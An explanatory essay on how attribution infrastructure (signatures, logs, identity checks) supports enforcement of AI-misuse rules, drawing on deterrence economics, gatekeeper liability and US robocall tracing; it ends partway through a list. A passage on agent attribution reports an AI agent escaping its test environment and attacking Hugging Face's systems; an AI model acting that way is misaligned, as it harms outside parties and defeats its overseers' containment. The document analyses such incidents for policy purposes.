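# Attribution infrastructure and the enforcement of rules on AI misuse

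## Why a rule on misuse depends on finding who broke it

Attribution infrastructure is the standing technical and legal arrangements that connect an AI output or action to the tool, account, person or company responsible for it. It includes digital signatures on calls and files, logs at AI companies, public registers and identity checks on customers. In law, it matters mostly for conduct rules, which forbid or require an act. A ban on cloned voices in unsolicited calls is one example. Breaking a conduct rule carries a penalty that somebody has to bear.

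A case from November 2026 shows how hard it can be to find who is misusing AI. *Stolen Faces* (Steel, 2026) describes a network of at least 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts that push divisive videos about the US–Canada trade war to Canadians. The operators take the faces of real influencers, add AI voices and redraw the lips, so that the influencers appear to read scripts, often written by AI. Since 7 August the accounts had posted 3,201 videos, with 22.1 million views. Steel concludes that the operation is almost certainly based outside North America but does not identify who runs it.

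Suppose Canada had a rule against putting words into a real person's mouth without consent, with a heavy fine attached. (Whether some existing law already covers these videos does not matter here.) Before the fine means anything, an official has to get through five steps:

1. Detect the violation, which here means establishing that the influencer never said the words.
2. Attribute it to a person or company.
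3. Reach that person or company, through the official's own jurisdiction or the help of another state.
4. Impose a sanction.
5. Make the sanction stick, so that the offender pays or stops and does not reopen under another name.

The last step is easy to forget. US regulators announced large robocall fines for years and collected very little of the money.

Could the influencers sue? Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, explain that private suits work well for broken contracts and accidents because the victim usually knows who was responsible, and the prospect of damages gives them a reason to act on that knowledge. Where victims do not know, society may have to rely on public investigation and prosecution, but investigators still have to find the person responsible.

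### What a larger fine can and cannot do

The standard model of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a paper that first appeared in 1968, treats an offender as someone who compares what an offence will bring with what it is likely to cost. If *p* is the probability of conviction and *f* is the punishment, then

expected penalty = *p* × *f*

A risk-neutral offender, meaning one who cares only about the average outcome, commits the offence whenever the gain exceeds *pf*. Becker's *p* covers everything up to conviction, so it can be split along the steps above:

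*p* = P(detected) × P(attributed, if detected) × P(reached, if attributed) × P(sanctioned, if reached)

A made-up example shows why the split is useful. If detection is 90%, attribution is 1%, and the other two factors are 50% and 80%, then *p* is 0.36%, or fewer than four offences in a thousand. Perfect detection would raise *p* only to 0.4%, while raising attribution to 50% would raise it to 18%. Spending money on better deepfake detectors therefore does little for deterrence while attribution is the weak factor.

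An obvious reply is to raise *f*. Polinsky and Shavell show that, for a fixed *p*, the right fine for an offence that does harm *h* is *h*/*p*, because the expected fine then equals the harm. For a harm of $1,000 and a *p* of 0.36%, the fine is about $278,000. Becker argued that, because catching people costs money and raising a fine costs almost nothing, society's cheapest policy with risk-neutral offenders is to let *p* fall close to zero and raise *f* until their product is high enough.

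So the claim that a larger fine cannot make up for a tiny probability depends not only on Becker's formula but also on a ceiling on what the offender can lose. That premise is safe, because raising a fine beyond the offender's wealth adds no deterrence. If the offender in the example has $20,000, the highest possible expected fine is 0.36% of that, or $72, against a harm of $1,000. Raising the statutory fine from $20,000 to $20 million would leave the expected fine at $72. Prison raises the ceiling, and Polinsky and Shavell would use it only after fines have exhausted the offender's wealth, but the state must first have the offender in custody. If *p* is exactly zero, the expected penalty is zero however high the ceiling is.

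Evidence on crime also suggests that the probability of punishment deters more than its severity. Becker quoted a judge's remark that "certainty of detection is far more important than severity of punishment", and noted that, if the pattern holds, offenders must on balance like risk. Nagin reviewed the research in *Deterrence* and narrowed the principle, concluding that the certainty of apprehension deters more than the severity of what follows. The National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, adopted the same view in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016). We can only guess whether the principle applies to people who run influence networks from another continent, though nothing in Becker's reasoning suggests that distance would make them fear a fine more.

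Attribution also has to be accurate. Let *a* be the chance that a detected offender mistakenly escapes a penalty, and *c* the chance that an innocent person who comes under suspicion is penalised. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the offence is worth committing whenever the gain exceeds *p*(1 − *a* − *c*)*f*. Equal increases in *a* and *c* therefore weaken deterrence by the same amount. Penalising innocent people weakens it because someone who may be fined anyway has less reason to obey the rule. Spoofing, the falsifying of an identifier so that something appears to come from another source, can cause both errors at once by letting the offender escape and shifting the blame to someone innocent.

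### Three links between an output and a person

To attribute AI misuse, an investigator must connect the output to the tool that made it, the tool to the account that used it, and the account to a person or company. In the Canadian case, the relevant account is the one at whichever company supplied a video's voice or lip movements, if a company supplied them. This is separate from the publicly visible TikTok account that posted the video.

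Most methods supply only one link between an AI output and the person responsible for it. A watermark, a hidden statistical signal in AI output, can show that a certain company's model produced a recording, but it can't identify the customer if every customer's output carries the same signal. The company's logs connect each request to an account, but an investigator has to know which company to ask and what to search for. An identity check ties an account to a legal name, but doesn't show what the account produced or whether the named person was using it.

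In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) study this problem for AI agents, which browse, send messages or run code on their own. They argue that agents are no more anonymous than humans, but the evidence is split between the victim and the company that hosts the model. The victim sees the harmful actions but not the model or account behind them. The company has account-linked logs but does not see what the agent did in the outside world.

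Their main example is the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack and began to reconstruct it, while OpenAI separately noticed anomalies in its own evaluation. No one knew whose agent it was until the two investigations converged. The conditions were unusually favourable for investigators, since both companies were capable and the operator was not hiding, but Hugging Face still had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the attack traffic.

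Chocron and colleagues propose that an authorised body, such as a law-enforcement agency, place a distinctive marker where the agent will read it. In the simplest version, the marker is an odd reference code in a support message. The body then asks the AI company to search a narrow time window of its logs for the marker. A match connects the agent's behaviour to an account, which covers the first two links. The third link still requires legal process and a truthful name on the account. The method also fails if operators run a model entirely on their own machines, as anyone can with an open-weight model (one whose parameters are free to download), because no outside company has a log to search.

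Sometimes the third link leads to several people. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that passes a task to a second agent, which calls on a third party's add-on, which fetches sensitive data from an outside service. The log records the second agent's request but not that the first agent started the task, so it shows the immediate actor but not the full chain of responsibility. *SARC* (2026) proposes that every log entry name who requested the action, which agent planned it, which carried it out, with what tool, on whose authority and under which constraints. That would help inside an organisation that wants to keep good records, but someone running a fraud has no reason to keep them.

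### The case for attribution

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) make the broad argument for building such links into AI in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. They write that malicious uses could be "harder to address if all agents acted anonymously". They use the term identity binding for authenticating the identity of a person or company and then linking it to an agent or its actions. They compare it to licence plates, which connect a car to a driver through a registry. For example, tagging an agent's internet phone calls with the identity of whoever controls it would give scam victims somebody to pursue. Existing accounts already do part of this, but some services can attribute an action only to a pseudonymous user, not a legal person.

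That claim is more cautious than the thesis that attribution is a precondition for conduct rules. Chan and colleagues want it to be possible to identify someone, but not necessarily required everywhere. They also note that less anonymity can expose people to harassment, discourage whistleblowers and inhibit the expression of new ideas. They therefore suggest that a trusted intermediary might hold the identities and release them only when needed, much as internet providers share information about their users in criminal investigations. *SARC* goes further and ranks attribution as the most consequential governance question in multi-agent systems, above optimisation and conflict resolution.

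The strong thesis follows from the formula in a narrow sense. If a rule works by punishing offenders, and the chance of attributing an offence is zero, the expected penalty is zero. In practice the chance is rarely zero. Chocron and colleagues concede that existing methods are sufficient for individual incidents, where investigators combine platform records, infrastructure logs, payment trails and court orders until they have a name. But they doubt that this can keep up, since every incident needs its own investigation across several organisations. They compare the problem to the US government's catalogue of software vulnerabilities, whose staff processed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell further behind. The case for infrastructure, rather than skilled investigators alone, therefore depends on the volume of incidents. It is strong for scam calls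 and fake accounts, and much weaker for a rare, grave attack that justifies months of work.

### Doing without the offender's name

A more basic objection is that rules on misuse need not work by punishing offenders. In *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, Zittrain (2006) found that lawmakers who could not reach individuals online had mainly tried either to change the technology so that people became identifiable, which is the aim of attribution infrastructure, or to enlist intermediaries.

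In *Gatekeepers*, the classic account of intermediaries, the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman (1986) defined gatekeeper liability as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from wrongdoers. He had accountants and lawyers in mind, but online the gatekeeper may be a host, a phone company, an app store or a payment firm. Gatekeeper liability is attractive because a gatekeeper can refuse service without knowing who the offender is. TikTok and Instagram can together close the 293 accounts and remove their videos, whether the operator is a government or a teenager.

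Several scholars have argued for holding intermediaries liable for misconduct on the internet. Lichtman and Posner (2004), in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable*, questioned internet providers' near-immunity for the spread of malicious code. Ronald Mann and Seth Belzley favoured targeting payment firms. In an email that McCullagh forwarded to a mailing list (*How to regulate the Net?*, 2005), Belzley called such liability likely the most effective way to end certain illegal conduct online.

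Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, make an economic case for holding platforms liable. Many bad actors are judgment-proof, meaning they have too little money to pay for the harm they do. The ceiling on *f* is near zero for them, so fines would not deter them even if every offence were traced. Platforms have money and can monitor automatically. They may also earn revenue from the harmful activity, so without liability they have too little reason to stop it. The paper's examples include the anonymous users who circulated sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift. On this argument, identifying those users one by one would accomplish less than making the platforms pay.

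Kraakman's test for when to rely on gatekeepers, as Zittrain quotes it, has four conditions: practicable penalties cannot deter serious misconduct; private incentives for gatekeepers to act are missing or inadequate; gatekeepers can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever alternatives wrongdoers have; and legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost. AI misuse often meets the first condition, but it is doubtful that it meets the third. Zittrain's example is Grokster, a file-sharing company that lost in the US Supreme Court in 2005. The ruling had no practical effect on the use of that kind of software because newer versions needed no central company. Open-weight models put AI developers in a similar position, because a developer cannot refuse service to someone who already has the model.

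Gatekeeper liability has other drawbacks. In *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017), which discusses law firms and banks, Tuch observed that gatekeepers depend financially on the clients they are supposed to police and may put more effort into escaping liability than into preventing wrongdoing. CDT's *Shielding the Messengers* (2012) warned of the opposite problem online, that the threat of liability makes intermediaries less willing to carry what users post. Tuch and Kraakman both treat gatekeeper liability as a supplement to direct liability, and Perry and Zarsky, writing on anonymous defamation, ask which combination of the two is cheapest.

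Two further substitutes need even less information about the offender. The first is a product rule, which requires the maker of a tool to do something, such as build in a safeguard, and penalises failure to do it whether or not harm follows. Polinsky and Shavell compare this to oil shipping, where it may be easier to inspect a ship's tanks than to work out which ship leaked. The second is to harden the target so that the offence fails. Hugging Face, for example, did not need to identify OpenAI to contain the intrusion. By Becker's figures, Americans spent about $2 billion on alarms, guards and similar protection in 1965, compared with a little over $4 billion of public money for police, courts and prisons.

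Hardening the target is the only one of these alternatives that requires no attribution. A product rule requires a maker who can be identified and reached. A gatekeeper needs to know which account to refuse and needs some way to recognise an operator who returns under a new name. Gatekeeping still requires less attribution than punishment, because a gatekeeper can often act after identifying only an account, while a court would need to identify a person. How much less depends on how easily an offender can replace the account.

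## US robocall law from 1991 to 2019

A robocall is an automated phone call that plays a recorded or artificial voice. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* gives school closure notices and appointment reminders as examples of useful robocalls. The United States has had conduct rules against unwanted robocalls since 1991, with heavy penalties, but for decades most violators faced little risk of punishment. Like much AI misuse, illegal robocalling is cheap and is done remotely and in high volume.

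Two agencies enforce most of the federal rules. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates communications, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices.

### The conduct rules

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 bans artificial or prerecorded voice calls to home phones unless the person called has consented, there is an emergency or another exemption applies. For mobile phones, the ban also covers calls made with automatic dialling systems. The FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025) describes a further requirement that recorded messages begin by stating who is calling and include a phone number or address. This is a kind of attribution rule, but it relies on offenders to identify themselves. People who receive more than one unlawful sales call from the same company within a year can also sue, if they can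 identify the company.

In 2003 the FTC created the National Do Not Call Registry, a list of numbers that telemarketers may not call, with exceptions for political calls, surveys and some others. By 2017 the penalty was up to $40,000 per violation, according to FTC testimony (2017). A million such calls could in theory cost the caller $40 billion, so small fines were not the problem. In other testimony, the FTC called the Registry a great success with the thousands of legitimate telemarketers who subscribe to it each year. Those companies have known names and addresses, and a business to lose. The mass prerecorded calls that followed came over the internet, often from people who were hard to identify or locate and had no legitimate business to lose.

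The Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009 bans spoofing, but only when the caller knowingly sends false caller ID with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. Congress had reason to require intent, because some spoofing is harmless, such as when a doctor calling a patient from a mobile phone may want the office number to appear.

The 1991 Act had two procedural weaknesses. The FCC had only one year to act on a violation, and it could not fine a caller outside its regular supervision until it had issued a warning and the caller had offended again. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Telephone Robocall Abuse Criminal Enforcement and Deterrence Act* (2019) gives the example of Adrian Abramovich, whom the FCC held responsible for nearly 100 million robocalls in three months. The calls offered holidays under the names of Marriott, Hilton and other companies that had nothing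 to do with them. In 2017 the FCC proposed fining Abramovich $120 million, all of it for the false caller ID, and gave him only a warning for the robocalls themselves.

The committee pointed out that an offender who received a warning could set up again under a different corporate name. The FCC then had to identify the same person a second time. An FCC official had asked Congress as early as July 2013 to drop the warning requirement and lengthen the time limit, according to Inside Global Tech's *FTC FCC Testify Before Senate on Robocall Fraud* (2013). Congress did both in the TRACED Act of December 2019.

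### Cheap calls and hidden callers

Fifty years ago, a long-distance call within the United States cost 25 to 50 cents a minute, and phone companies rounded up to the next full minute. Wholesale rates for calls to US mobile phones are now below a cent a minute, and the FCC notes that many companies bill in six-second steps. A million calls in which the person answers and hangs up within six seconds would have cost at least $250,000 at the old rates, but now cost less than $1,000.

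David Frankel described the resulting business at a July 2019 hearing, published as the Senate Special Committee on Aging's *Combatting Robocall Fraud* (2022). Frankel runs a telecommunications company and helped set up the industry's tracing effort. A robocaller who takes $100 from each of 50 victims a day can collect $100,000 a month and keep about $70,000. A small internet phone company that puts 100 million robocalls a month onto the US network might earn $50,000 to $100,000 in profit. That is at most a tenth of a cent per call, which leaves little money for checking who the customers are.

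Callers could also choose what number to display. *Fake Caller ID Schemes* (2019), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, found that free software could turn a computer into a router that displayed a constantly changing set of numbers. Many scammers picked numbers that looked local. In one call-blocking company's data, such calls rose from 2% of robocalls in January 2016 to 23% in December 2018. One person complained to the FTC about a sales robocall that displayed their mother's number, so an investigator who trusted the caller ID would have pursued her instead of the caller.

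The alternative was to trace the call itself, which took a long time. *Jäger* (Adei, Madathil and colleagues, 2024) explains why. The caller's phone company, the originating provider, passes the call to another company, and it may go through several more before it reaches the victim's phone company. Each company knows only the one before it and the one after it. Routes change from moment to moment, so an investigator can't predict the path. Only the originating provider knows anything about the caller beyond the number the caller claimed, and the victim's phone company doesn't know which company that is.

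The evidence existed, because phone companies keep detailed records of each call so that they can bill one another for carrying it. But the records were spread across separate companies, and an investigator had to work backwards, learning from each company which one to ask next. Before the industry organised its own tracing, each step required a separate subpoena. USTelecom, a trade association, quotes an FCC estimate that one such trace took at least four subpoenas and two to three months. The FCC had only one year to act, so a single trace could use up a quarter of that time.

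Even a successful trace might not identify the caller. Frankel spoke of robocallers in India whom the originating provider knew only by a Gmail address. FCC officials told GAO that a lack of foreign cooperation could make it exceptionally difficult to follow a trail outside the country.

### More complaints and very little money

Robocall complaints to the FTC rose from about 1.7 million in 2014 to 4.5 million in 2017, according to *Prepared Testimony of Joshua M. Bercu*, who heads the industry's tracing group. Complaints are an imperfect measure because publicity can raise them and one person may complain several times, but call volumes rose too. YouMail, a company that sells call blocking, estimated 29.1 billion robocalls in 2016 and 47.8 billion in 2018, including legal ones. A competitor, Hiya, counted 26.3 billion unwanted robocalls to mobile phones in 2018. GAO concluded that nobody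 could reliably estimate the national trend, though every analytics and blocking company it interviewed had seen an increase.

In March 2019 the Wall Street Journal obtained the FCC's collection records under the Freedom of Information Act. Its story, which Fox News carried, reported that the FCC had ordered violators of the 1991 Act to pay $208.4 million since 2015, of which the government had collected $6,790. The FTC had collected $121 million, or about 8% of the $1.5 billion it had won or requested in robocall and Do Not Call cases since 2004.

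The FCC's collection rate was therefore about 0.003%. At that rate, a $6 million fine would yield about $195 on average, compared with about $484,000 at the FTC's rate.

The $195 figure depends heavily on two fines from 2018, one of $120 million against Abramovich and one of about $82 million. Together they made up 97% of the FCC's total, and both were less than a year old. Without them, the rate is roughly 0.1% and the $6 million fine would be worth about $6,000, which is still much less than the example robocaller's weekly profit.

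GAO looked at a different set of cases, those involving false or blocked caller ID, and found that the FCC had collected $25,970 of about $205 million in fines. Nearly all of the money collected came from one $25,000 fine, paid in full, apparently by someone who had placed 31 spoofed calls to stalk another person. The FCC had collected nothing from the callers responsible for tens of millions of calls.

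### Why identified offenders did not pay

Regulators had already identified everyone who owed a fine, so the unpaid fines show a failure to enforce sanctions rather than a failure to attribute the calls.

The law firm Kelley Drye attributed the non-payment partly to procedure in *Battle Over Collection of Robocall Fines Illustrates Broader Enforcement Issues*. The FCC cannot sue to collect its own fines and must refer them to the Justice Department, which may have more urgent work. If the department sues, the offender is entitled to a fresh trial on the facts, and the case often ends in a settlement for less than the fine. Some offenders are also abroad, which causes further delay.

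Companies that hold FCC licences usually settle, because they need a good relationship with their regulator, so unpaid fines fall mostly on small companies and individuals. Many of them told the FCC, probably truthfully, that they could not pay, but it fined them millions anyway. Kelley Drye suspected that the FCC knew it would never collect the money and wanted to send a message or put the offenders out of business.

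In its 31 spoofing cases, the FTC obtained about $363 million in judgments and collected about $31 million, or roughly 8%. FTC officials told GAO that the amount collected was all or nearly all of what the defendants had to pay, since many judgments suspended part of the sum for people without the means. The FTC may therefore have collected most of what it could. Its headline total, like the FCC's, reflects the scale of the offences more than the offenders' ability to pay.

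Later figures support treating the failure to trace calls and the failure to collect penalties as separate problems. Tracing became much easier after 2019, but collection did not improve. The FCC reported that neither it nor the Attorney General collected any penalties for these violations in 2024. By then, it listed ten cases referred to the Justice Department for non-payment, the oldest being Abramovich's, from August 2018.

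Fines also remained rare. Commsrisk's *FCC Withheld Data from 2024 Robocall Report to US Government* compiled FCC figures showing two robocall fines in 2020, two in 2021, none in 2022 and three in 2023. The FCC issued one more in 2024. Eric Priezkalns argued in the article that identifying criminals does not deter them if they know that nobody will punish them. That is right, but fines are not the only punishment. The FTC obtained court orders against the defendants in all its completed spoofing cases, and some of the orders banned people from all telemarketing. Of the 25 spoofing cases that the Justice Department listed for GAO, 20 led to prison sentences. Courts can impose these sanctions on offenders who have no money, but only if the offenders have been identified.

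### The callers nobody named

No agency published a count of the robocallers that regulators never identified, and it is hard to see how one could have, but the number of enforcement cases gives a first impression. GAO listed 62 federal cases involving spoofed or blocked caller ID from 2006 to mid-2019, though the Justice Department's part of the list was incomplete. By November 2019 the FTC had brought 147 cases of all kinds against robocallers and Do Not Call violators. According to the Justice Department's *Report Detailing Government Efforts Combat Robocalls Released Congress*, the FTC's cases reached more than 500 companies and 400 individuals, during a period when complaints could reach 4.5 million in a single year.

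Judging by call volumes, the great majority of illegal robocalls probably came from people whom no agency had named in a case. Abramovich ran one of the largest spoofing campaigns the FCC had investigated, yet his 100 million calls were only a little over 1% of the 7 to 8 billion robocalls that Americans received in an average three months of 2016 and 2017, by YouMail's figures. Even if half of all robocalls were legal, his share of the illegal ones was below 3%. In June 2019 the FTC and its partners announced a sweep against defendants allegedly responsible for more than a billion calls. That is about 2% of YouMail's total for 2018 alone, and the calls may have been spread over several years.

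Not all of the unnamed share reflects a failure of attribution. Officials told GAO that they lacked the staff to pursue every violation and chose cases partly by how likely they were to succeed. The FCC was less likely to bring a case if the calls came entirely from abroad. Some callers therefore escaped because they were out of reach abroad, or because nobody investigated them. The unnamed share is best read as an upper limit on the attribution failure. But failure to trace a caller is hard to separate from a decision not to investigate, because an agency that needs months of subpoenas to trace one call will not try to trace many.

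When the harm was serious enough, investigators did find the people responsible. Postal inspectors traced a false-prize scheme, which used spoofed Washington numbers, to a call centre in Costa Rica. They identified about 1,800 victims, who had lost more than $10 million in total. Prosecutors charged nine people, and the two leaders received sentences of more than 20 years. Three of the nine were still fugitives in July 2019.

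Either failure alone would have defeated deterrence. If the FCC had collected every fine in full but identified only 1% of offenders, the expected cost of a $6 million fine would have been $60,000 by Becker's formula, less than a month's profit for the robocaller in Frankel's example. If it had identified every offender but collected at its 2019 rate, the expected cost of the same fine would have been $195.

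The same call volumes suggest that the number of large offenders was manageable. Frankel's illustrative figure of 3 billion illegal robocalls a month would require about 90 operations of Abramovich's size, or 30 phone companies carrying 100 million calls each. Frankel guessed that a few dozen US internet phone companies, out of perhaps a thousand, were in a position to carry such traffic. These companies were inside the country and held the only record that could connect a call to a customer. But the FTC had no power over phone companies acting as common carriers, that is, offering their service to the general public. Frankel told the senators that regulators' indictments and notices against robocallers did not even name the companies that had let the calls in.

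## How phone calls in the United States were made traceable

After the TRACED Act became law on 30 December 2019, enforcement turned to the phone companies that let illegal calls in. Congress directed the FCC to make phone companies sign the caller ID of their calls, and to register one industry group to trace suspicious calls. The FCC added a deadline for answering trace requests, a public register of phone companies and a procedure for cutting companies off. A phone company that will not identify the source of a call can now lose the ability to pass calls to any other phone company in the country.

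In one scam from early 2025, people received a recorded call from "Mary" or "Kimberly", supposedly from Walmart, about a $919.45 order for a PlayStation 5, and were told they could press 1 to cancel it. Some who responded reported reaching a live operator who claimed to work for a federal agency or asked for personal details such as social security numbers. According to the FCC's *Final Determination Order and Removal Order* (2026), the calls entered the network through the company SK Teleco. Whoever placed them was a customer of SK Teleco or of one of its customers.

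### Signing the caller ID

STIR/SHAKEN is the system by which phone companies digitally sign caller ID. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) describes what happens to a call:

1. The caller's phone company (the originating provider) creates a short digital record. It contains the company's own name, the caller's number and a grade for how well the company knows the caller.
2. The company signs the record with a private key that only it should hold. It attaches the record to the message that sets up the call, along with the location of a matching public key.
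3. Other companies on the route pass the message along.
4. The terminating provider, the phone company that serves the recipient, uses the public key to check the signature.

The check fails if someone altered the number on the way. If it succeeds, the terminating provider knows which phone company signed the call, but the signature doesn't identify the caller.

The grade is called an attestation, and it has three levels:

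- **A (full):** the signing company knows the customer and the customer's right to use the number.
- **B (partial):** the company knows the customer but can't vouch for the customer's right to the number.
- **C (gateway):** the company vouches for neither. Calls from abroad often get a C, because the US company that signs them received them from another phone company and doesn't know the caller.

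Terminating providers use the grade to help decide whether to connect a call, label it "spam likely" or block it, and many phones show a tick beside a call with an A. But the Congressional Research Service points out that STIR/SHAKEN examines only routing data, so it can't detect a scam or an AI voice. A fraudster who has legitimately rented a number can get an A under the rules. The grade is also only a claim by the signing company, and Lingo Telecom gave an A to calls that used a cloned Biden voice and displayed somebody else's number.

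Signatures are useful only if someone controls who can sign. An industry body, the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority, sets the conditions for issuing and revoking signing credentials. A company called iconectiv applies those conditions and gives each approved phone company a token, which the phone company presents to one of 11 certification authorities to obtain a certificate. Certificates expire, and the phone company must present its token again to renew, so a company that has lost its token can't renew.

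A phone company may hire a contractor to sign its calls, but under rules the FCC adopted in November 2024, the company must choose the grade itself and use its own certificate. Otherwise the signature could lead an investigator to a contractor that had never dealt with the caller.

The FCC required large phone companies to sign calls on their internet-based networks by 30 June 2021, and extended the duty to nearly all others by the end of 2023. Older networks are the main technical gap. The signed record travels inside the message that sets up an internet call, and the way older networks set up calls has no place for it. If one company on the route uses such a network, the signed record is lost there and the next company receives an unsigned call.

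The Congressional Research Service reports that large carriers had put STIR/SHAKEN on more than 95% of their networks by early 2026, but that only about 45% of all call traffic was "fully signed", its term for calls given an A. It attributes the gap to old equipment, the cost to small companies, and technical problems with international calls. In May 2026 the FCC proposed that companies in the middle of a route sign any unsigned calls that reach them from older networks. These companies will rarely know who the caller is, so their signatures would mostly show where a call rejoined the internet-based network.

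### Tracing a call company by company

A signature can shorten an investigation but often can't complete it. The Industry Traceback Group (2025), which the FCC has registered to trace calls, found a signing company on the route in 70% of its tracebacks, and reported that the signer was also the originating provider in 55%. To trace the remaining calls, and to prove where any call originated, the group has to follow the call back through each company's records.

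The trade association USTelecom set up the group in 2015. The group starts each trace from a particular suspicious call and doesn't monitor calls in general. YouMail, for example, lets its customers flag voicemails from robocallers and sends the recordings to the group. A bank whose name scammers are using can request a trace, sometimes for a fee. Law enforcement agencies supplied more than 800 of the 5,014 calls the group traced in 2024. Before it starts a trace, the group has to be satisfied that the source is credible, the traffic looks fraudulent, abusive or unlawful, and the case is worth the effort.

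The group then notifies the terminating provider through an online portal. That company looks up which company handed it the call and enters the name. The group asks that company the same question, and continues until it reaches the originating provider or can trace the call no further. If it reaches the originating provider, that provider has to investigate its customer and, if the calls were illegal, act to stop them. The group may also pass the results to the FCC, the FTC, the Justice Department or state attorneys general.

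Phone companies now have to answer these questions without a separate subpoena for every link. From May 2021 the FCC required them to respond "in a timely manner", and since 8 January 2024 they have had to respond within 24 hours. A traceback has 4.9 links on average, so it would take about five days if every company used its full 24 hours. A trace by subpoena could take two to three months. Agencies still send subpoenas, but they can now send one to the group and receive the whole route. The FCC obtained its evidence about the Walmart calls this way.

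| Industry Traceback Group figures | 2023 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tracebacks of suspected illegal robocalls | 3,737 | 3,606 |
| Tracebacks of live scam calls | 607 | 1,408 |
| Average links per traceback | 5.9 | 4.9 |
| Completed tracebacks that ended with the caller warned or cut off | 84% | 69% |
| Companies that left three or more requests unanswered | 94 | 77 |
| Subpoenas and similar demands to the group | 198 | 330 |

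The group traced only about ten robocalls a day in 2024. It treats each one as a sample from a larger campaign. This is reasonable because a campaign may consist of millions of nearly identical calls, and one trace can be enough to find the company that lets them into the phone network.

The fall from 84% to 69% is harder to interpret, and the group's letter doesn't explain it. Even 69% overstates the system's effectiveness, because it includes warnings as well as disconnections, and a customer who receives only a warning keeps the service. It also excludes every traceback that could not be completed. The share of traced callers who lost their phone service was therefore below 69%, perhaps far below.

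Some tracebacks reach a dead end because a company doesn't answer, and others because its answer doesn't help. The group reported repeated cases in which the trail led to an impostor using the name of a real phone company. It also reported that a growing number of companies claimed they could not find the call in their records. In about 7% of completed tracebacks, a company reported that someone had broken into a customer's system or account to make the calls. That may be true in many cases, but it doesn't tell the investigator who made them.

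In response, the group now places responsibility on the company that named the impostor or the uncooperative source, and refers cases to regulators where appropriate. If a company can't produce a real source for a call, the trace ends with that company, so it has a reason to check who is sending it traffic before accepting it.

### Losing the connection

The Robocall Mitigation Database gives phone companies a strong reason to answer traceback requests. The FCC opened this public register in April 2021, at first only for companies that serve callers or recipients, and later extended it to every company on a call's route. Each company must state who it is, what service it provides and how it tries to prevent illegal robocalls. It must also commit, under penalty of perjury, to answer traceback requests within 24 hours. The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database*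 (2026) reports more than 11,000 filings.

A phone company may accept calls directly only from companies in the database. If the FCC removes a company, all the others must stop taking its calls, except calls to 911 and certain other emergency traffic. The ban also has some effect on foreign companies that the FCC can't fine or summon, because the US company at the other end of the connection must refuse their calls.

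The FCC can also order other companies to block a phone company that lets in illegal calls. It has to go through three stages:

1. It sends a notice that identifies suspicious calls. The company must investigate, block the traffic unless it was legal, and report back.
2. If the company doesn't reply, replies inadequately or keeps sending similar calls, the FCC issues an initial determination order. The company gets a last chance to respond.
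3. If that fails too, the FCC may issue a final determination order. Every company that takes calls directly from the offender must block all of its traffic from 30 days after the order, and may start sooner.

SK Teleco went through all three stages. It did not dispute originating the Walmart calls, but between 31 March and 11 April 2025 it failed to answer traceback requests about 16 calls. The FCC sent its notice on 2 December 2025. SK Teleco replied that it had blocked the accounts behind the Walmart calls in April, and that its email system had sent the traceback requests to spam. It claimed that it had identified the customers behind the 16 calls, or was about to, but it never named them. When the FCC issued its initial order in April 2026, SK Teleco signed for the letter but did not reply. On 12 June the FCC issued the final order and removed the company from the database.

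The FCC did not name a robocaller in its order. It could punish SK Teleco without finding out who "Mary" worked for, because the company had failed its own duty to answer. The punishment also did not depend on collecting a fine, though the actual scammer may have lost only a supplier.

In November 2026 the FCC applied the same approach to eight companies, including Quantum Link VOIP and Globe Tech Solutions. Keith (2026), in *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests*, reported that the FCC removed them from the database on 13 November for failing to answer repeated traceback requests, and gave other companies two days to block all their traffic. The FCC did not have to prove that the calls were illegal.

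Blocking took two days, but the steps leading to it took far longer. According to an FCC order of 27 August 2026 (FCC, 2026), one of the eight companies, Advantage Investors, had left requests unanswered since February 2024. The FCC warned the companies in September 2025, then waited eleven months before giving them a final 14 days to reply. For Advantage Investors, enforcing the duty to reply within 24 hours took more than two years and eight months. Enforcement this slow would have had little effect on a robocaller who expected to use a phone company for only a few months.

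The FCC told Keith's publication that it had removed more than 1,400 companies since January 2025, most of them probably for faulty filings rather than for ignoring tracebacks. Nearly all of the removals came in August 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FCC removed 185 companies early that month, all of which had appeared in at least one traceback, and more than 1,200 others later in the month. The larger batch followed a December 2024 order that told 2,411 companies to correct faulty filings. Removals over filings have continued on a smaller scale. In March 2026 the FCC (2026) told 35 companies to fix their filings or explain themselves, and it later removed the 14 that did neither.

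Paperwork matters because a register would be of little use to an investigator if nobody could identify the companies in it. But the total is a poor measure of how often the FCC has punished refusals to trace calls.

### Knowing the customer and the upstream provider

Even a perfect traceback ends at the originating provider's customer records. If these contain only a Gmail address, as in the cases Frankel described to the Senate, the investigator has identified the phone company and an email account but not the caller.

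Two FCC rules are meant to prevent this. The know-your-customer rule requires originating providers to take "affirmative, effective measures" to keep new and renewing customers from making illegal calls, including knowing who those customers are. The know-your-upstream-provider rule requires each of the other companies on the route to take "reasonable and effective steps" to ensure that the companies it receives calls from are not using it to send large volumes of illegal traffic into the country.

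Neither rule requires particular checks. This flexibility has some advantages, since a family buying a phone line presents less risk than a call centre that wants to make a million calls a day, and robocallers can adapt to a fixed checklist. But it also makes violations hard to prove, because a company that asked for little more than an email address can argue that it thought this was enough.

In 2026 the FCC proposed more specific rules in three steps:

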